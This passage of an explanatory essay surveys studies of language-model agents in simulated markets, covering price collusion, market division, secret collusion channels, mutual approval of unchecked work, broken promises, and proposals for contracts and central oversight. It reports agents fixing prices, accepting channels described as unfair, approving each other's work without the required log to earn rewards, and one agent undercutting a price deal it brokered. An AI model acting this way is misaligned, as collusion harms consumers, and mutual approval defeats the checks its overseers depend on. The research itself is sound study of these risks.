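Prices settled above the competitive level. Under one set of instructions, total profits came close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. To find out why prices were high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its prices substantially. The main result also held for GPT-5.2, a much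 newer model.

However, an agent may fear a price war that its rival would never start. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for this by copying a market in progress, forcing one agent to cut its price in the copy, and comparing the rival's behavior in the two versions. Of nine agents that had instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. Other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller interested only in current profit would have matched about a third of it, but it still reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

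Tran and Yu also trained small models against programmed rivals. Some learned to keep prices high against a rival that copied their last price. Others learned to match the cuts of a rival that kept undercutting them. When they paired copies of each kind, both kinds could earn the same cartel profits. Only the second kind made undercutting unprofitable, and only in four of nine training runs. High prices alone are therefore weak evidence that anyone is enforcing them.

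In market division, competitors leave each other's territory alone. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which two agents running on the same model acted as firms and chose how much of two products to make. Each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up alone in one market, and consumers' gains fell to about 73% of the competitive level. Some specialization made sense because each firm had a cost advantage in one product, but consumers still lost from the lack of competition.

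Agents never went back into a market they had left. Under the experiment's formulas, a firm with a monopoly in its cheaper product earns 1,800 per round, and re-entering the other market would add about 200 for one round. If the rival then returned to full competition, the firm would earn about 1,444 per round, so the threat of retaliation would be more than enough to keep it out. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents understood this. But they did not force an agent to re-enter, so they cannot say whether its rival would have retaliated.

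Agents can also restrain their bids. In one experiment in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two agents bid for shares of a resource, and each received a share in proportion to its bid. If both bid 0.5, each gets half and a net payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but has a net payoff of 0.9, and the seller collects 0.2 instead of 1. One agent dropped its bid to 0.1 as a signal and kept it there when the other bid 0.2. Over repeated runs, the pair approached the best joint outcome. The agents were following instructions to signal with low bids, match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploited them.

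*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that language-model sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, but pressure from an authority figure to make more profit increased it and made it start sooner.

### Can agents choose their accomplices?

The researchers chose the competitors in all these experiments, and no agent could expel another. Agents have more freedom in Vending-Bench Arena, where they run rival vending machines for a simulated year and can choose whom to email and whom to supply with money or products. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, classified 2,583 emails between agents running on 13 models. They judged 12.6% to be misaligned, and about a fifth of those involved collusion.

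In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 told a rival that several operators had been discussing prices, proposed $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water, and offered to share its supplier contacts. A cartel could withhold access to suppliers from a member that undercut its prices, but this agent did not make its offer conditional on the rival agreeing to the prices. Li and colleagues examined what agents wrote and whether they kept their promises, but not whether they cut off rivals that undercut them.

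A later run of the simulation shows why a cartel needs such a penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two rivals to sell drinks that cost $1.50 for no less than $2.15. The rivals had no referral list to remove it from if it broke the agreement. According to Reece (2026), who summarizes a TechCrunch report, Sol then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Another model came closer to using trade as leverage. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a report by Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, describes an agent that planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

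The experiment with the most explicit partner choice used games instead of markets. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a secret communication channel or secret strategic hints, and told them that these were unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted had to pick a partner, who also had to agree. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the offers.

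Partner choice sometimes hindered collusion. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused, so hardly any of these alliances formed. But Claude's refusal depended on how the offer was worded. When the offer did not mention unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints about half the time.

Replacing one member may not break up a club either. Cahyono's own experiment used pairs of agents that checked each other's work. The rules required them to see a complete log before approving anything, but the log was too long to send, and approval usually earned a reward. Pairs learned to approve each other's work without the log.

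Cahyono then replaced one agent with a newcomer that had no memory of the arrangement. While the reward continued, mutual approval returned within five rounds in half of the runs with one model, 13 of 15 with another and all 15 with a third. After the reward stopped, the newcomer never approved unverified work. Once the full log could be sent, even agents that had been colluding immediately rejected nearly all faulty work. A buyer that finds two sellers vouching for each other should therefore fix how it checks their work as well as replace one of them.

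None of these experiments let agents expel a member for undercutting the agreed price. Agents in them propose price agreements, choose accomplices and sometimes plan to exploit a rival's dependence, but that they would form a club that expels undercutters is an inference. A direct test would give three sellers a referral list and the power to remove each other from it, then record whether they removed a member that undercut them, one that botched files, or both.

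### Telling a useful club from a harmful one

A price above cost doesn't prove that a club is harmful. As with efficiency wages, buyers may have to pay extra so that sellers have something to lose by cheating. At $5, the sellers in the example make $1 per file, which can be a fair price for reliability. At $7, buyers together pay $60 a week more for the same clean files. If a club's rules protect buyers, its penalties should fall mainly on members that do bad work, and buyers should be better off even after paying the extra.

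A club's rules for joining and leaving are easier to check than the right price. A useful club admits any seller whose work passes its tests and expels members whose work fails them. The three sellers would refuse a careful newcomer that charged $5 and keep a careless member that charged $7. A buyer's agent could look for this pattern by comparing the test results of listed sellers with those of sellers the club turned away. Rules based on an agent's origin, or on which company's model it uses, also fail to meet the standard for a useful club unless they predict the quality of the work.

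The outcome also depends on whether outsiders can form a rival group. If excluded sellers can reach buyers, carry their ratings with them and start their own list, a club that overcharges will lose customers to them. If buyers see only the club's list, even a rule that began as quality control can end up keeping prices high. In the stationers' cooperative case, the Supreme Court similarly asked whether the group controlled something that others needed in order to compete.

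### The law as of 2026

American law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices or divide markets, even if they use software to do it. The harder question is what counts as an agreement. Daniel Glad addressed it in *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech he gave in May 2026 as head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department. In his view, two firms that feed confidential data into the same pricing model may have agreed to collude if each understood that its data would shape the prices recommended to the other. Intent lies with the people who knowingly rely on such a system, even if an autonomous agent does the coordinating, and blaming the model is no defense.

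This is a prosecutor's position. The courts have not yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, according to *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. In civil cases, a Seattle court allowed a price-fixing claim over rental software to proceed, while other courts dismissed two claims about hotel software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves. In a November 2025 settlement, the rental software company RealPage agreed to use only rental data at least a year old and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

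In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating Hilton, IHG and Marriott over suspected sharing of sensitive data through a pricing tool, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*. Two days later, the CMA published *AI and collusion* (2026), which identifies four risks. One, as summarized in Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, is that rivals explicitly agree to collude and use algorithms to carry out, monitor and enforce the agreement. The three sellers' referral list would fit this description if their owners had agreed to the $7 rule.

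Competition law is aimed at agreements between people, so it is harder to apply to agents that keep prices high without communicating, as those in Fish and colleagues' study did. It applies more easily to a club that relies on expulsion. The members need a common rule, a way to learn who broke it and a joint decision to stop dealing with the offender, and software that does all this usually leaves a log.

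## What can leaving not enforce, and what works there instead?

The three sellers' price agreement harms buyers, but only the sellers can break it up by leaving, and they profit from staying. Leaving protects an agent only from its own partner. Even then, it deters a cheat only if three conditions hold. The cheat must stand to lose more in future business than it can gain by cheating now. The victim must be able to cut the cheat off from the benefits of cooperation, and must have someone else to deal with.

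### Victims outside the deal

Suppose a data-cleaning seller returns perfect files but also copies the phone numbers of the buyer's customers and sells them to advertisers. The buyer has no complaint. Those customers are harmed, but they have no dealings with the seller to end. They could stop shopping with the buyer's company, but only if they trace the unwanted calls back to it.

Partner choice can even make this worse. If the phone numbers bring in $1 per file, the seller can charge $1 less than a seller that keeps them private, and buyers that compare prices and results will prefer the cheaper seller. The remedy has to come from outside the partnership, such as a law that makes the seller or the buyer compensate the people affected.

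### Thefts larger than the business

Suppose the seller earns $60 a week and has a 99% chance each week of staying in business for another. It can expect 99 more weeks, worth $5,940, so even a permanent shared blacklist can't cost it more than that. If one client's payroll file lets the seller redirect $50,000 in wages, the threat of lost business won't stop it. A deposit of more than $44,060 could make up the difference, but removing the bank details before sending the file is much cheaper.

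Lost business is also a weak deterrent to carelessness that rarely does damage. Suppose the seller saves $1 per job by not making a backup, and one job in 10,000 destroys a database that costs $100,000 to rebuild without one. Each skipped backup costs buyers $10 on average, but it costs the seller only 59 cents in expected future business. That is less than the $1 saved, so the seller keeps skipping backups.

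Liability for the full damage would add $10 to the seller's expected cost, but only if its owner can pay. An owner with $2,000 to lose faces a total expected cost of 79 cents and still saves money by skipping backups. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that has to pay the whole claim has a reason to check for backups.

### Benefits that nobody can withhold

A buyer can stop sending files to a bad seller, but some benefits reach everyone, including those who don't contribute. Suppose three sellers maintain a public list of common misspellings, which helps all of them find duplicates. Each has 1 unit of effort to keep or contribute. Every unit contributed becomes worth 1.5, which the three share equally. If all contribute, each gets 1.5. If one keeps its unit while the others contribute, it gets 2 and the other two get 1 each.

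The contributors can refuse to trade with the free rider, but it will keep using the list. If one contributor stops contributing in protest, the free rider and the remaining contributor each lose 0.5. A password would let the contributors shut the free rider out. It is harder to shut agents out of a public website that slows down when they send too many requests, because an agent can return under another name.

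### Nobody better to deal with

Captive buyers stay with a bad seller because moving costs too much. A buyer with only one possible seller is also stuck, even if moving is free. So is a buyer whose possible sellers all run on the same model, if that model misreads European dates. Leaving would punish one seller for a fault that they all share and may be unable to correct.

In their paper on agent economies, Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible sources of harm, including the underlying model, the software around it, the user's request and attacks by other agents. They expect liability to depend on which of these caused the harm. In the example, that would put pressure on the model's developer, which can fix the fault. They also recommend open standards that let agents from different companies find and deal with each other, which would give some captive buyers an alternative.

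### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests mechanisms that might work where leaving doesn't. Its language-model agents play four games:

- In the **prisoner's dilemma**, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2.
- In the **traveler's dilemma**, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2 and the other earns it minus $2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
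- In the **trust game**, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.
- The **public goods game** has three players and the same payoffs as the list of misspellings.

The researchers added one of four mechanisms to each game. With repetition, agents kept the same partners, and each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. With reputation, agents met random new partners every round and saw each partner's recent record. One version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.

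Mediation and contracts can work even if agents meet only once. A mediator is a program with published rules that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates to it. The mediator might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise. In the data-cleaning trade, an agent that didn't delegate would then face a defector and earn at most 0 instead of 2.

A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose each side of the data-cleaning trade must pay the other 1.5 if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still earns 2. If one side cheats while the other cooperates, the cheater earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is less than it would earn by cooperating. In the experiment, agents proposed their own mediators and contracts and voted on them, and a contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

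The six contestants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each to maximize its own points and ran every combination three times. In the table, 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The single-game figures are the paper's average payoffs converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | Average after selection |
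|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% | 100% |

Contracts beat repetition by the widest margin in the public goods game, where a player cannot withhold its contribution from a free rider without also withholding it from everyone else. Mediation did much worse there than in the prisoner's dilemma, likely because one agent's refusal to delegate can end cooperation for all three, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate.

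The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Under those conditions, repetition produced almost full cooperation, which is encouraging for decentralized enforcement among capable agents that keep the same partners. But the simulation only changed the proportions of these six models, so it doesn't show what a new agent built to exploit them could do.

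Contracts also moved money between players. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 56%. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. All these contracts were enforced perfectly, because the software tracked every move and made every payment. A contract for clean data would also need a reliable way to count the remaining duplicates.

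### Why did cooperation fall when partners changed?

Agents that kept the same partners achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation, while those that changed partners every round achieved at most 32%, even though they could see each other's records. In theory, reputation can sustain full cooperation in these games, so the shortfall probably comes from how the models used the records.

The agents punished partners with bad records but didn't reward those with good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, and they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Some models explained their choices in terms of reciprocity when partners were fixed, but never when partners changed. With changing partners, 58% of their explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other player.

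Bad records also accumulated from the start, because the models other than Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. The researchers suggest that free riders can get away with more when partners keep changing, and that a few of them can spoil everyone's interactions. Disputes become harder to judge too, because every later partner has to work out who was at fault.

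Cooperation was lower when agents saw the records of earlier partners, even though these could show that an agent had defected only to punish a cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under reputation also tended to be higher when records were shorter and, oddly, when another round was less likely.

No condition in *CoopEval* let agents choose or leave their partners. A good record could therefore get an agent better treatment from its next partner but not more partners, and an agent that cheated always got another partner. Roberts's simulated donors and RepuNet's agents, which could choose partners as well as see reputations, cooperated far more than the agents in *CoopEval*. Its low scores for reputation are therefore evidence about records without partner choice. The paper mentions games in which players can stay with a partner or look for another, but only as separate work.

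### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, from July 2026, tests agreements that agents reach in conversation. Two agents cross a small board of red and blue tiles, and each step uses up a chip of the tile's color. One agent starts with 14 chips, all red, and the other with 14, all blue. An agent earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise.

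The agents can promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing forces them to keep those promises. They play only once, so neither risks losing future deals. Six models each played 80 boards against a copy of themselves. They broke 32% of their promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another model turned the agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically. In a second version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the other model decided at each turn whether it covered the move. The table shows results for boards on which each agent needed two chips from the other:

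| Contract | Games in which both reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Code | 79% |
| Ordinary language | 46% |

Both kinds of contract covered an average of about 2.6 of the four tiles the agents needed between them in each game, so they still had to trade for the rest. Agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed less than half as many further trades as agents with coded ones. When they rejected a trade, they nearly always argued that the contract had made it unnecessary. A vague agreement can therefore be worse than none if it makes agents think they have settled everything.

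On other boards, where one agent could reach the goal alone, coded contracts raised the weaker agent's reward by 68% but didn't significantly change the stronger agent's. A contract can make both sides keep a promise, but an agent with a good outside option has little reason to sign one that brings it nothing. The stronger agents could have demanded more in return, but about half of the coded contracts on these boards gave both sides the same number of tiles.

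### Choosing rules instead of partners

Agents can also leave one set of rules for another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran 15-round games with seven agents each. In every round, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's common pool, which grew by 60% before the group's members shared it equally. Members of the group with sanctions could then pay 1 token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away.

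If all seven agents are in one group and six contribute everything, the seventh gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. If each of the others spends 1 token to punish it, the seventh loses 18 tokens. Sanctions can therefore target a free rider without reducing what the contributors provide for each other, which leaving could not do in the shared list example.

The design follows a 2006 experiment with people, most of whom eventually moved to the group with sanctions. The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, differed widely:

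| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% by the end | 18.3 | Almost none by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 69% |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence, and suggest they may just have preferred positive interactions. They also found that reasoning models cooperated less. This difference may not hold for newer models, since those in *CoopEval* nearly always defected in one-off games whether or not they reasoned first.

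This was not partner choice, because the software changed the agents' labels every round and nobody could follow a good partner or avoid a particular free rider. Being able to choose rules also helped free riders, since o1-mini agents could escape punishment by joining the group without sanctions. Free riders in that group did little harm to contributors because each group had its own pool. In the shared-list example, however, a seller that rejected the rules would still benefit from everyone else's work. Rules for a shared resource therefore have to bind everyone who uses it.

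### The case for central oversight

A buyer can leave only after noticing that something is wrong, which may be too late in a market that runs at machine speed. Tomašev and colleagues' best argument for central oversight draws on the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse usually blamed on automated trading. They warn that a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the ordinary economy. Leaving makes a crash worse because every trader that sells to protect itself pushes prices down for the rest. The market therefore needs someone who can halt trading for everyone.

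One proposal has three levels of oversight. Automated overseers would watch the market, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud or wider danger. Automated adjudicators could then temporarily freeze accounts or transactions while they gathered evidence. People would decide only the hardest or most serious cases. All three levels would rely on records that nobody could alter without being detected.

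Regulators could also revoke an agent's credentials and expel it from the network, and the law might forbid dealing with unregistered agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when several agents cause harm together, the group should be held liable as a single entity, much like a company. That could work against a cartel whose members don't want to leave it.

Nobody has tested this system in a real agent market. A mistaken hold would cut an honest seller off from every buyer, as a mistaken entry on a shared blacklist does. An overseer that ran on the same model as the sellers might also miss the errors they share. Tomašev and colleagues accept that fully central coordination may not be feasible. They cite a traffic model in which the best overall outcome depends on decentralized competition, and they see central oversight as compatible with a market in which agents make their own deals.

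### The case for doing without a broker

*Scaling Trust* (2026), a research plan from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims to let agents make contracts "without intermediaries". It warns that if agents can deal with each other only through a shared platform, that platform controls their identities, rules and fees and can see everything they do. This is a serious objection to central infrastructure, because the platform would be a partner that nobody could leave. Someone would also need to restrain an overseer that could expel agents.

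ARIA wants to replace the broker's promises with cryptography and secure hardware. For example, a loan applicant could share its financial history with a lender and receive proof that the lender deleted it after the decision. That would prevent a harm that leaving can't undo, because an applicant that leaves doesn't get its data back.

Contracts that take little effort to draft might also bring outsiders into a deal. In one of the plan's examples, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents a small pollution fee before the vehicle enters their street. People would not bother to draft a contract over £0.02 of pollution, but software could. However, the vehicle's agent has no reason to pay unless some rule gives the residents a right to clean air or compensation. ARIA lists who should decide such rules as an open question.

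Cryptography can prove that a payment went through, but it can prove that a file is clean only if the parties can write a test for that. It can also hide misconduct. ARIA acknowledges that agents skilled in cryptography could collude against people, and the privacy that protects a borrower would also hide the three sellers' referral list from investigators.

The evidence for this approach is still to come. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme, which has nearly £50 million in backing, is preparing a physical test site where agents will run small businesses that trade and sell real products. ARIA expects the site to open in early 2027.

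The two proposals overlap more than their language suggests. Both want agents to have verifiable identities and to make commitments that software can enforce. They differ most over whether anyone should be able to stop a deal that both parties want. For harm to outsiders and for crashes, someone probably has to, because the parties may have no reason to stop by themselves. Most other harms call for less central power:

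| Harm | Example | What deters or contains it | What that requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor work for a regular buyer | Botched files | Leaving | Another seller and a way to notice bad work |
| Cheating in a one-off deal | Broken promises on the board | A contract or mediator | Software that can check what each side did |
| A theft larger than future business | Redirected wages | A large deposit or less access | Proof of the theft, or a way to work without the sensitive data |
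| A rare disaster | Skipped backups | Liability and insurance | An owner or insurer that can pay |
| Free-riding on a shared resource | The list of misspellings | Contract payments or sanctions | Rules that bind every user |
| Dependence on one provider | Records in a closed format | Open standards | A provider willing or obliged to adopt them |
| A fault that all sellers share | Misread dates | Liability for the model's developer | A way to trace the fault to the model |
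| Harm to outsiders | Sold phone numbers, price-fixing | Law and liability | An authority that can detect the harm |
| A fast-spreading failure | A flash crash | Automatic holds on trading | An operator with power over every account |
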